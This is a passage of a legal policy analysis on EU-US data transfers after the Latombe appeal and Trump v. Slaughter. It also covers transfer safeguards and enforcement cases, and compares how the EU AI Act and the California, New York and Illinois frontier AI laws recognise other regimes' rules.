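The General Court applied the settled rule that, in an action for annulment, the lawfulness of an EU measure depends on the facts and law at the time of its adoption. It therefore considered only what the Commission could have known on 10 July 2023. The press release, reproduced in IDPC's *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of the new framework* (2025), says the United States ensured adequate protection "on the date of adoption".

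In the first *Schrems* judgment, however, the Court of Justice had told courts to take later developments into account. Allioui sees the new ruling as a departure from that standard. Nash attributes the difference to the type of case, which seems the better explanation. Latombe asked the General Court to annul a Commission decision, so the court had to determine whether the decision was lawful when the Commission made it. Schrems's cases reached the Court of Justice through a national court that needed to know whether the decision at issue was still valid.

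Because of the cut-off date, the General Court cited the oversight board's bipartisan membership as a safeguard in September 2025, although Trump had dismissed its three Democratic members that January. The court noted that the Commission can amend or repeal its decision at any time if American protection weakens. But this leaves the response to the Commission, which has never permanently ended an adequacy finding on its own initiative.

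### The appeal to the Court of Justice

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) sets out four grounds:

- The General Court misjudged the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges, distorted the evidence and gave insufficient reasons.
- It was wrong to accept a tribunal without considering the formal nature of the text that created it.
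- It misread *Schrems II*, *La Quadrature du Net* and *Big Brother Watch* when it held that bulk collection needs no prior authorisation.
- It contradicted itself and made an error of law in accepting the president's power to update the list of bulk collection purposes.

Latombe did not renew his pleas on automated decisions and data security. He also does not challenge the 2023 cut-off date in any of his four grounds of appeal, so the Court of Justice could reject the appeal without considering anything that has happened in Washington since. It could also find that he had no right to sue, which would leave the validity of the adequacy decision unresolved. If he wins, the Court can either annul the adequacy decision or send the case back to the General Court.

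In May 2026, Scott reported that the judges would hear arguments no earlier than the end of the year. As of 19 November, Latombe was still waiting for a ruling, according to Duball.

### What changed in Washington

The January 2025 dismissals left the oversight board without a quorum. In November 2025 the dismissed members were still contesting their removal in court, and Nash thought the board probably could not open new investigations. The review court can still hear complaints, but without a working board, its handling of them gets little independent scrutiny.

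Congress has also renewed Section 702, the surveillance law at issue in *Schrems II*, without writing Europeans' new safeguards into statute. These safeguards still depend on the executive order, which Trump had not rescinded or cut back by May 2026.

The largest change came on 29 June 2026, when six of the nine US Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the legal limits on when the president could remove FTC commissioners were unconstitutional. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump had dismissed both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, investigates businesses and sues them in court. Because the Constitution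 gives that power to the president, they concluded, he must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect judges of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court also did not explicitly address "inferior officers", who hold limited power and work under a more senior official. The Court's older rulings allow some protection for certain inferior officers, but the Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have cast doubt on those rulings.

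### Has the finding lost its basis?

Noyb, the campaign group founded by Max Schrems, wrote to the Commission the next day and asked it to repeal the adequacy decision in an orderly way. Noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026) notes that the adequacy decision mentions the FTC more than 250 times. The EU treaties and Article 8 of the Charter require an independent authority to supervise data protection, and the FTC was supposed to be its American counterpart. Noyb argues that EU law now requires a kind of authority that the American Constitution prohibits, so the conflict will outlast the current administration. It thinks the ruling also applies to the review court and the oversight board.

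The EDPB was more cautious. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, its chair, Talus (2026), reminded the Commission that its adequacy decision explicitly relies on the limits on removing FTC commissioners. She asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the DPF, but did not call on it to suspend or repeal the decision.

Officials from both sides answered the critics at a conference in November 2026. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce said the FTC was still able and obliged to enforce companies' promises. He cited the FTC's existing orders against companies and its commitment letters to the European Commission. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission largely shared his confidence, but said the matter was under "ongoing assessment". She added that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the DPF, not government access to data.

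Greenstein's reply shows that the FTC has kept its powers, but the objection is that the president can now dismiss commissioners who use them in ways he dislikes. This could matter if the FTC ever had to act against a large American company with friends in the White House. The European Commission has a better argument. Article 45 of the GDPR requires it to "take account" of independent supervision along with many other factors, so it could argue that American protection is still adequate overall. Noyb would reply that the Charter makes independence a condition, so strengths elsewhere cannot make up for its absence. The Court of Justice has not yet decided this question in a case like the FTC's, but noyb probably has the stronger position, since the Court judges adequacy against the Charter.

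Noyb is less convincing about the review court. Christakis and colleagues argue that *Slaughter* limits what Congress can impose on the president, not what the executive can impose on itself. They cite *United States v. Nixon*, in which the Supreme Court held that a regulation protecting the Watergate special prosecutor bound the government while it was in force. They also classify the review court's judges as inferior officers and stress that *Slaughter* left the question of adjudicators undecided. This last point is less secure than the others, because the three dissenting justices doubted that adjudicators could be exempt from the majority's reasoning. Christakis and colleagues also have some stake in the outcome, because they had suggested basing the review court's independence on an executive order and a regulation.

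Even if they are right, a president can still revoke the order. Trump revoked more than 80 executive orders on the first day of his second term. According to Christakis and colleagues, the regulation is harder to remove because the government would have to follow the same public, reasoned procedure required to adopt it. This would give the Commission some warning, but the American government could still abolish the review court. Nash thinks a president is unlikely to revoke the order unless he also wants to end the adequacy decision.

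The consequences of an annulment would depend heavily on which half of the DPF failed. If the Court of Justice annulled the decision because the FTC is no longer independent, the Lyon employer could switch to standard contractual clauses, under which European authorities supervise the exporter. The order's limits on surveillance would still protect the payroll file. If those limits or the review court failed, the clauses would be at risk too, because exporters have to consider the same surveillance law when they use them.

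### Still in force, on different facts

The adequacy decision still describes FTC commissioners as protected from dismissal without cause. That was true when the Commission adopted the decision but no longer is. The decision nevertheless remains binding, as noyb accepts. Schrems was preparing a new challenge in August 2026 but had not filed it by 19 November.

This gap protects companies from losing their legal basis for sending data every time a foreign government changes something. However, the people whose data they send may have less protection than the decision assumes while officials assess the change or judges wait to hear a case. An AI authority could face the same gap if it recognised a foreign testing body set up by executive order. A new president could quickly abolish the body, and developers could continue to rely on the recognition until someone withdrew it.

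The authority would be safer listing in its recognition decision the foreign laws, orders and institutions the decision depends on, and requiring a new assessment by a fixed deadline if any of them changes, than recognising only regimes based on statutes. The American case doesn't quite support a statutes-only rule, because the FTC's independence was statutory and had lasted for ninety years, whereas the executive order of 2022 is still in force.

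## What must companies do when no adequacy decision covers them?

If the Court of Justice annulled the decision on the Data Privacy Framework, the Lyon employer could still send the file to its payroll company in Chicago, but it would have to arrange the protection itself, as it already must with the one in Nairobi. Article 46 of the GDPR allows the transfer if the exporter provides "appropriate safeguards" and the people concerned have enforceable rights and effective remedies. The article lists several kinds of safeguard, including approved codes of conduct and certification schemes. In practice most companies use standard contractual clauses, and some multinationals use binding corporate rules.

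### Standard contractual clauses

The current clauses are in the annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021). A company that uses them unchanged needs no permission from a data protection authority. There are four modules, and the parties pick the one that fits their roles:

- **Controller to controller:** the Lyon employer sends staff data to an insurer in Nairobi, which decides for itself how to use them.
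- **Controller to processor:** the employer sends its payroll file to the Nairobi payroll firm.
- **Processor to processor:** a payroll firm in Paris, working for the employer, passes some of the work to a subcontractor in Nairobi.
- **Processor to controller:** a payroll firm in Paris works for a Kenyan company and sends the results back to it.

Under the second module, the Nairobi firm may use the file only on the employer's instructions. It must keep the data secure, report breaches, get the employer's agreement before hiring a subcontractor, submit to audits, and delete or return everything when the work ends. The employees do not sign the contract, but they can enforce most of these promises against either company in an EU court.

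The clauses also cover government access. Both companies must declare that they have no reason to believe Kenyan law or practice will stop the Nairobi firm from keeping its promises. They must write down the assessment behind this declaration and show it to the data protection authority on request. If a Kenyan agency demands the file, the Nairobi firm must tell the employer and, where possible, the employees. It must check whether the demand is lawful, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds, and hand over no more than it has to.

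The employer must suspend the transfers if the Nairobi firm can no longer keep its promises. The court upheld the clauses in *Schrems II* because they impose this duty. If the firm is not complying again within a month, the employer can end the contract and demand the data back. But the employer can act only if it finds out about the problem. A firm under a secrecy order must try to have the order lifted, but if it fails, the employer may never learn that an agency has the file.

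### Binding corporate rules and the exceptions

Binding corporate rules suit a group that constantly moves data among its own companies. Besides the liability and audit provisions described earlier, the rules must set out the group's structure, the data and countries involved, the data protection principles, how staff will be trained, and how people can complain.

The group applies to one lead authority, usually in the country of its European headquarters. One or two other authorities help review the draft rules, and the group normally has to revise them several times. The lead authority then sends its draft decision to the EDPB, which has eight weeks to give an opinion and can take six more. After that, the lead authority can approve the rules. The overall process has no deadline, and lawyers usually tell clients to allow one to two years or longer. Even with approval, the group must assess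 the law of each destination country.

The exceptions in Article 49 also cover transfers necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. Authorities read the exceptions narrowly, so they are no substitute for safeguards when data flow regularly.

### The six steps, for a hospital

After *Schrems II*, exporters knew they had to assess foreign law but not how. The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021) gave them a method, which most people now call a transfer impact assessment. Digital Policy Alert's *Adoption of final version of Recommendations 01/2020 on cross-border personal data transfers* lists its six steps. For example, a hospital in Lille that wants to use a cloud provider in a country without an adequacy decision could use this method to assess that country's law.

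The hospital first finds out which records are transferred and where they go. It has to include the provider's subcontractors and any support staff who can open the records from another country.

**Step 2, check the transfer tool.** It chooses the standard contractual clauses, with the module for sending data to a processor.

**Step 3, assess the destination.** Suppose the country's law lets its intelligence service order a provider, without a judge's approval, to hand over any data it holds, and gives foreign patients no remedy. Judged by the text of that law alone, the clauses fail. But DataGuidance reports that the final version of the recommendations lets an exporter consider how authorities use the law in practice, including the importer's own experience. The hospital could go ahead if it documented, from reliable sources, that the service does not apply this law to medical data or to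 such providers. The provider's statement that it has never received an order would not be enough.

**The fourth step is to add protection.** If the law is a real threat, the hospital needs measures that bring the protection up to the EU level. Another promise from the provider is rarely enough, because the provider would have to break it when an order arrived, so the measures usually have to be technical.

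**The fifth step is to complete any formalities.** The hospital can add encryption requirements to the contract without authorisation, but it needs authorisation to change the standard clauses or add terms that contradict them.

**Step 6** is to check again. The hospital has to repeat the assessment if the country passes a new surveillance law or the provider opens a support centre somewhere else.

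At step 4, everything turns on what the provider does with the records.

| Service | What the provider can see | Does a technical measure solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing backups that the hospital has already encrypted | Unreadable data | Yes, if the hospital keeps the key |
| Analysing records under code numbers for research | Medical data without names | Yes, if nobody there can work out who the patients are |
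| Running the hospital's patient record system | Readable records | No |
| Logging in to the hospital's own servers to fix faults | Readable records | No |

The hospital encrypts the backup records before they leave Lille. If an intelligence service orders the provider to hand them over, it gets data it cannot read. The encryption must be strong enough to resist that service's code-breakers for as long as the records need to stay confidential, which for medical data can mean decades. The key must stay with the hospital, or with someone it trusts in the EEA or a country with an adequacy decision. Many cloud services encrypt data but hold the keys themselves, which does not help because the authorities can order them to decrypt it.

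The research records are a harder case. If the hospital replaces names with code numbers and keeps the list matching the two in Lille, most patients are safe from being identified. But a file that gives a patient's age, home town and rare disease may identify her without the list.

A provider that runs the record system has to decrypt the records to search them, display them or check for dangerous drug combinations. Mondaq's *EDPB releases recommendations for supplementary measures for transfers of personal data* notes that, in its 2020 draft, the EDPB considered its listed measures ineffective both in this situation and with remote access for business purposes. The EDPB kept that position in the final text for countries where excessive access powers apply in practice. The hospital would have to choose another provider, or use this one only for backups.

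So encryption works best when the foreign company does little with the data. It would not help the Lyon employer, because the payroll firm has to read the salaries to calculate pay.

### Meta and Uber

Meta's is the largest case so far. It had signed the 2021 clauses and added measures of its own, but the Irish Data Protection Commission found that these did not make up for the defects in American surveillance law that the Court of Justice had identified in *Schrems II*. The Irish authority planned only to order Meta to suspend its transfers, but some of its European counterparts objected. The EDPB instructed it to impose a fine as well, because the transfers were systematic and continuous and involved a huge volume of data. The fine, issued in May 2023, was €1.2 billion. Meta never had to stop its transfers, because in July, before the suspension deadline, the European Commission adopted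 the Data Privacy Framework decision, an adequacy finding for the United States.

In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to its American headquarters for more than two years without a valid transfer tool to safeguard it. The data included identity documents, location data and payment details, and for some drivers criminal and medical records. More than 170 French drivers had complained through a human rights organisation.

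Uber had removed the standard clauses from its internal agreement in August 2021 because its headquarters was itself subject to the GDPR. Under the Commission's decision on the 2021 clauses, they are not meant for importers in that position. The Dutch authority followed the EDPB's view that such a transfer still needs a safeguard, and it did not accept that Uber could rely on Article 49 instead. Uber called the fine unjustified and said it would contest it. Its complaint about the confusion is fair, since the Commission and the EDPB disagreed on the law and Uber was fined as a result. Still, Uber could have written its own clauses and asked the authority to approve them, and its drivers had no protection in the meantime.

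### TikTok and the quality of an assessment

The most recent large case concerns how good a transfer impact assessment has to be. TikTok kept its European users' data outside China, but employees in China could open it remotely. In spring 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million. According to Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026), €485 million of the fine was for the transfers and €45 million was for failing to tell users about them properly. The authority also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it did not comply with the GDPR within six months.

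TikTok argued that the data stayed on servers in Singapore and the United States, but the High Court in Dublin did not accept this. According to the Chinese legal commentary *TikTok案之后，中企出海欧洲数据跨境合规如何破局* on Mondaq, the court reasoned that an employee who opens a record remotely loads it into the memory of a computer in China, which is already processing there. TikTok's factual position had also weakened because the company admitted in 2025 that it had stored a limited amount of European data in China, as The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* reports.

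TikTok also argued that an exporter only has to satisfy itself that the data are adequately protected. The court rejected this argument in June 2026 and held that an exporter must be able to demonstrate that the protection is adequate. According to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the regulator only has to find a gap in the company's own assessment and does not have to examine Chinese law independently.

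This makes enforcement much easier, since an authority can act without first becoming an expert on every foreign legal system. But it also means the court did not decide whether Chinese law is good enough. Another company with engineers in Shenzhen can't tell from TikTok's failed assessment whether a better one could pass.

TikTok did succeed in having the corrective orders set aside. The court told the regulator to reconsider them because it had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why the company's newer privacy measures made no difference to the orders. By the end of June, the regulator was reconsidering the ban, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). The fine is also unsettled, because in July the High Court referred four questions about Article 83, the GDPR's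 provision on fines, to the Court of Justice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*.

The transfers have continued throughout. In November 2025 the High Court put the ban on hold during the appeal because, RTÉ reports, the risk to users was limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok from a suspension was almost impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court left the hold in place in April 2026, since a judgment was close, but made such delays harder to get in future by requiring a company to have a strong case that it is likely to win at trial. Mondaq's *Raising The Bar* notes that the Supreme Court treated money spent on obeying a regulator, even one that later loses, as a cost of doing business in a regulated sector.

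### When the Commission itself had to pay

The smallest award was against the European Commission, which writes the standard clauses. In March 2022 Thomas Bindl, who lives in Germany, registered for an event on a Commission website using its "Sign in with Facebook" link, which sent his IP address to Meta in the United States. No adequacy decision covered the United States at the time, and the Commission did not claim to have any safeguard in place. Only Facebook's general terms governed the link. In January 2025 the General Court ordered the Commission to pay him €400 for the uncertainty about what happened to his data, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025).

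His other claim about transfers, which concerned Amazon's delivery network, failed. One connection had gone to a server in Munich, and another reached the United States only because a technical adjustment on his side made him appear to be there.

The case falls under a separate regulation for EU institutions, so it does not bind courts that apply the GDPR, although the transfer rules are similar. One visitor's €400 claim is trivial, but 10,000 such claims would total €4 million. Linklaters' *Bindl v Commission* raises the prospect of class actions for this reason. Both sides have appealed, and Meta has joined the case in support of the Commission, according to MLex's *Meta can support EU Commission in joined appeals over data transfers* (2025).

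The Court of Justice may limit such claims in another case. A man used software to find German websites that load fonts from Google's servers and to visit them automatically. He then demanded compensation because each visit had sent his IP address to the United States. Hunton's *Advocate General Issues Opinion on Dynamic IP Addresses and GDPR Compensation Claims* reports that the court's adviser, Maciej Szpunar, proposed in November 2026 that people who deliberately provoke such breaches should receive no compensation. His opinion is not binding, and it would not affect ordinary visitors.

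### A payroll department judging a foreign state

The weakness of all these routes is that each exporter has to judge a foreign state's law for itself. Two hospitals could use the same provider, read the same surveillance law and reach opposite conclusions, and perhaps neither would hear from a regulator. Exporters also have an incentive to approve the transfer, because they have often chosen the supplier and agreed on a price before they do the assessment.

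The best argument for the arrangement is that a company can assess a single transfer. The Lille hospital can see that its encrypted backups are safe in the country where its cloud provider stores them, even though the Commission would have to reject that country as a whole. Unlike the Commission, the company also knows what its data reveal and who will handle them.

But authorities could analyze foreign statutes and publish the results, so that thousands of companies don't each have to study the same ones. They have started to do this. The EDPB commissioned a study of government access to data in China, India and Russia, which appeared in 2021, and the French authority's guide takes exporters through an assessment question by question. The guide does not evaluate any country's law, however, so a small company still has to do that itself.

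### What it costs, and how smaller firms cope

There is little good evidence on cost. In 2020 researchers at the New Economics Foundation and University College London estimated what British companies would pay, mostly to put standard clauses in place, if the EU refused the United Kingdom an adequacy decision. They put the average at about £3,000 for a micro business and £163,000 for a large company, and the national total at £1 billion to £1.6 billion. That works out to over £300 per employee in a firm of nine and £163 per employee in a company of a thousand.

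These figures are estimates for a scenario that never occurred, in a country whose law was almost identical to the EU's. A proper assessment of Kenyan or Chinese law should cost more, especially after the TikTok ruling. TikTok submitted at least three expert opinions on Chinese law and still lost on the main point. Few small companies could pay for even one such opinion.

Suspending data transfers can cost a company far more than the paperwork for continuing them. *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the court heard the suspension would cost TikTok $3 billion. TikTok had an incentive to give a high estimate, but if a company's engineers work in a country with inadequate data protection laws, a new contract cannot fix that.

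The big fines are almost no guide to how well smaller firms manage, since they all went to companies with large legal departments. The German font case is better evidence. Software that looked for websites with Google's default setting unchanged triggered transfers of data abroad more than 100,000 times. Some of those visits may have been repeats, and the operators may have had other grounds for the transfers, but many had probably never noticed they were exporting data. The Commission overlooked much the same problem on its own login page.

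Regulators probably see only a tiny share of the assessments that companies write, so a careless one can go unnoticed for years. But without these tools, the Lyon employer would have to move its payroll out of Nairobi, and Kenyan firms would lose European customers until their government obtained an adequacy decision. The tools cost companies more than an adequacy decision would, and an employer that misjudges Kenyan law is liable for the mistake. An AI authority that recognised whole countries would need a comparable route for developers in countries it had not recognised.

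## Which AI laws already recognise another regime's rules?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois let an authority recognise a foreign country's oversight of AI developers. The three state laws have recognition clauses, but these cover only US federal rules. Before California passed its law, OpenAI proposed a much broader clause that would also have covered the EU's Code of Practice.

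### The AI Act applies to the foreign developer itself

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not customers pay. It therefore covers a developer in San Francisco that sells access to its model in Europe. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text with the changes of July 2026, which did not alter this rule. For AI systems, meaning the products built on such models, the Act also applies when the output is used in the EU. For example, it covers a recruitment agency in Nairobi that uses an AI system to rank applicants for a job in Lyon.

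Article 54 also requires developers from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before releasing a general-purpose model there. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

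This is almost the opposite of an adequacy decision. The Commission relies on Japan's data protection authority to supervise companies in Japan, but the AI Office supervises the San Francisco developer directly and the developer must have a representative in the EU. No clause of the Act allows the Commission to declare foreign oversight of general-purpose models equivalent. Even if California copied the AI Act word for word, the developer would still have the same obligations to the AI Office. The 2026 amendments, which were meant to simplify the Act, did not add a power to recognise equivalent oversight.

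### Where the Act does accept something equivalent

Article 39 covers conformity assessment bodies, which test and certify products. Some high-risk AI systems, such as software that reads X-rays, need a certificate from one of them. A Canadian body could issue it only if the EU had an agreement with Canada and the body met the Act's requirements for European bodies or ensured an equivalent level of compliance. The body would test the software against EU requirements, so the agreement would recognise Canadian testers but not Canadian law. Such an agreement would not help the San Francisco developer either, because the Act does not require this certificate for general-purpose models.

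The wording closest to the GDPR's is in Article 2(4) of the EU AI Act. It exempts foreign public authorities that use AI systems when they cooperate with the EU or its member states on law enforcement, provided their country offers "adequate safeguards" for fundamental rights. The exemption might cover an American police agency, but it could not cover a developer. The article also doesn't provide for the Commission to decide which countries qualify or to publish a list of them.

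In July 2026 the European Union added two clauses under which compliance with one law can count under another. The first covers high-risk AI systems in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit where those rules give equivalent protection, for which systems and on what conditions, and it may not lower the overall level of protection. Under the second, authorities must treat a high-risk system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

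Both clauses operate within EU law, where one court interprets both sets of rules and the same legislature can fix either. Neither is true of California's law, so the clauses are a better precedent for drafting a recognition provision than for trusting another jurisdiction's rules.

### What signing the Code of Practice achieves

The San Francisco developer can sign the Code of Practice, which is open to companies from anywhere. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is presumed to meet its duties to the extent that the standard covers them, but the Act does not extend this presumption to developers that follow the Code.

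The Code gives signatories an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory still has to follow the Code, and the AI Office can still find that the company broke the Act. If the Commission imposes a fine, it must take commitments under the Code into account. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, has the same duties but must show by other adequate means that it fulfils them, and the Commission assesses those means.

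The European Union also changed the rule on how the Commission judges the Code itself. The Commission now assesses whether the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view of the Code's "adequacy". It must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states sit. Data protection law also uses the word "adequacy", but here the Commission measures a voluntary code against EU law. The new paragraph drops a provision that allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity throughout the EU.

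The "other adequate means" may be the closest a foreign developer can currently get to recognition. The San Francisco company could send the AI Office the safety framework it wrote for California and argue that the framework also satisfies the AI Act. The AI Office would then judge that company's document without making any finding about Californian law, which is closer to approving binding corporate rules than to an adequacy decision. If the argument worked, the developer would avoid some paperwork, but the AI Office would still have done a full assessment.

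### Three states that will accept federal rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The section on reporting, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, includes the recognition clause.

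The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer can then follow the federal document in place of the state's reporting rules.

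The second condition is easy to meet, because the document only has to be *intended* to deal with catastrophic risk, and the office does not have to find that it works. After the *Schrems* judgments, the European Commission could not approve a country on the basis of intent alone.

New York adopted nearly the same clause when it amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it "federal reciprocity", although the federal government accepts nothing from New York in return. The text published by the New York State Senate usefully adds that a developer choosing the federal route must send the state a copy of each federal incident report at the same time as it files the original.

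Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and its recognition clause is correspondingly stricter. As passed by the Illinois General Assembly, it asks three things of a federal rule:

- reporting duties at least substantially equivalent to the state's own;
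- an intention to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois Act;
- independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, under requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, after consulting the attorney general |
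| Power or duty | May designate | May designate | Must designate |
| What the federal rule has to match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits |
| State duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Potentially the whole Act |
| State's normal reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Copies of federal reports to the state | No | Yes | No |
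| If the federal rule no longer qualifies | The office must revoke the designation | The office must revoke the designation | The agency must update its website guidance |

Differences in reporting deadlines alone could lead the three states to different decisions about the same federal rule. If a federal agency required reports within ten days, California could accept this as stricter than its own rule, but New York and Illinois would have trouble calling it substantially equivalent to 72 hours. Developers could then rely on federal compliance only in California.

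California and Illinois can recognise a federal rule that does not require developers to report incidents to the state. Once a developer has switched to the federal route, the state might learn of an incident only from the federal government or the press, yet its attorney general would still have to decide whether the developer reported it properly. New York solves this with very little extra work by having copies of incident reports sent to the state. An authority that recognised a foreign regime would need such copies even more.

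The states do not recognise one another's laws and have mostly relied on copying instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice, but developers still have to plan for different agencies, audits and whistleblower rules. Even without recognition, developers can reuse some documents. In New York, a developer meets its duty to publish a transparency report if it includes the required information in a larger document, such as a model card. It could presumably use the same model card in Illinois, which also accepts them, and as evidence in Brussels.

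### How the Illinois procedure would run

Suppose Congress passes a law in 2028 that requires developers to report incidents to a federal agency within 48 hours, control catastrophic risks and undergo annual audits.

The first step is designation, in which the Illinois agency compares the federal law with the Illinois Act and consults the attorney general. If the law meets the conditions, the agency names it on its website and explains how developers can opt in. California and New York would need to adopt a formal regulation instead. None of the three clauses explains how close "substantially equivalent" has to be, so a lot depends on the agency's judgment, as with essential equivalence.

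The San Francisco developer can then opt in by declaring to the agency that it intends to comply with the Illinois Act by complying with the federal law. It can revoke the declaration later, and the Act sets no notice period or minimum term.

After the declaration, Illinois deems the developer compliant with the Act "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard. It is not entirely clear how much this covers, because the clause refers to the whole Act, which also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to disclose their owners. A federal law could meet the conditions without covering either. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reads the clause as replacing only the "corresponding requirements". This reading makes more sense, because otherwise a developer could drop its whistleblower hotline by promising to follow a federal law about audits.

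Now suppose a model causes an incident and the developer reports it to the federal agency after 60 hours. Because the developer opted for the federal law, it has missed that law's 48-hour deadline, and the Illinois Act treats this as a violation of state law even though Illinois's own deadline is 72 hours. In California, a developer that had opted for the same federal rule could break state law on the third day, although California's own rule would have given it fifteen days.

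The violation in Illinois may not carry a penalty. Large developers face up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the penalty section lists particular failures, such as not reporting an incident as the Act's reporting section requires. Missing a federal standard is covered in a different section and is not on the list. The attorney general could argue that a developer that misses the federal deadline loses its deemed compliance and must meet the state's own rule. That argument would work against a report sent a week late, but not against the one sent after 60 hours, which met the state's rule. California and New York avoided the problem by putting the recognition clause and the reporting duty in the same section.

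Illinois was also less careful about how recognition ends. In California and New York, deemed compliance stops when the state revokes the designation. In Illinois, it lasts until the developer revokes its own declaration, while the agency must update its guidance. If the agency took a federal law off its website, a court would probably hold that the law was no longer "designated", but a developer that had relied on it could argue otherwise.

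### Accepting the rule but keeping the enforcement

All three states examine the federal rule but not the federal supervisor. They don't have to ask whether the federal agency is independent, has enough staff or ever punishes anyone, although Article 45 of the GDPR requires the European Commission to consider questions of this kind for every country. The states can skip these questions because they keep the power to enforce. If the federal agency ignores a late report, the Illinois attorney general can still sue.

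This also explains why a guidance document can qualify. Guidance is usually voluntary, but the developer's declaration makes it binding under state law. The Data Privacy Framework also makes companies' promises binding, but the Federal Trade Commission has to prove deception, whereas the state statutes make failing to follow the declared document a violation. In Illinois, voluntary guidance would probably not be enough, because the federal document must *require* large developers to undergo audits.

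An AI authority could copy this design. For example, the AI Office could let the San Francisco developer follow California's rules on certain points and treat any breach as a breach of the AI Act. This would avoid the problem the Data Privacy Framework now has with a president dismissing the American supervisor. But the AI Office would have to understand Californian law well enough to enforce it, so the developer would save more work than the Office would.

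### Has any state used its clause?

California does not appear to have designated any federal rule under its clause, which was the only one in force in 2026. Those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. There may have been no suitable federal rule to designate. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes as consistent with his administration's preference for voluntary engagement with companies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the order sets up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. The firm thought a federal framework might qualify in Illinois if the administration adopted requirements for audits, incident reports and risk assessments.

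California requires less, so federal guidance on incident reporting alone could be enough. Illinois's agency *must* designate at least one federal rule that meets the conditions, and from January 2027 it may be unable to do so because no rule qualifies.

Foreign law cannot qualify in any of the three states, because every clause is limited to "federal" laws, regulations and guidance documents. This excludes the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice, however strict they are. A federal agency could conceivably issue guidance based on the EU Code, and a state could designate that guidance. But the state would be recognising the federal document, so later changes to the EU Code would have no effect there until the federal government copied them.

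States give up less by deferring to federal rules than they would by deferring to EU rules, which helps explain this limit. Congress can override state laws altogether, and Cooley noted in March 2026 that the White House was urging it to do so. By comparison, a state loses very little when it defers to a federal rule that is at least as strict as its own. If California deferred to the EU, it would be accepting rules made by a legislature that Californians don't elect.

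### OpenAI's proposal to California

OpenAI had asked for a clause without this limit. On 11 August 2025, while the Californian legislature was still considering frontier AI rules, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) recommended that California consider a developer compliant with state requirements once it had signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. One such agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models for capabilities relevant to national security.

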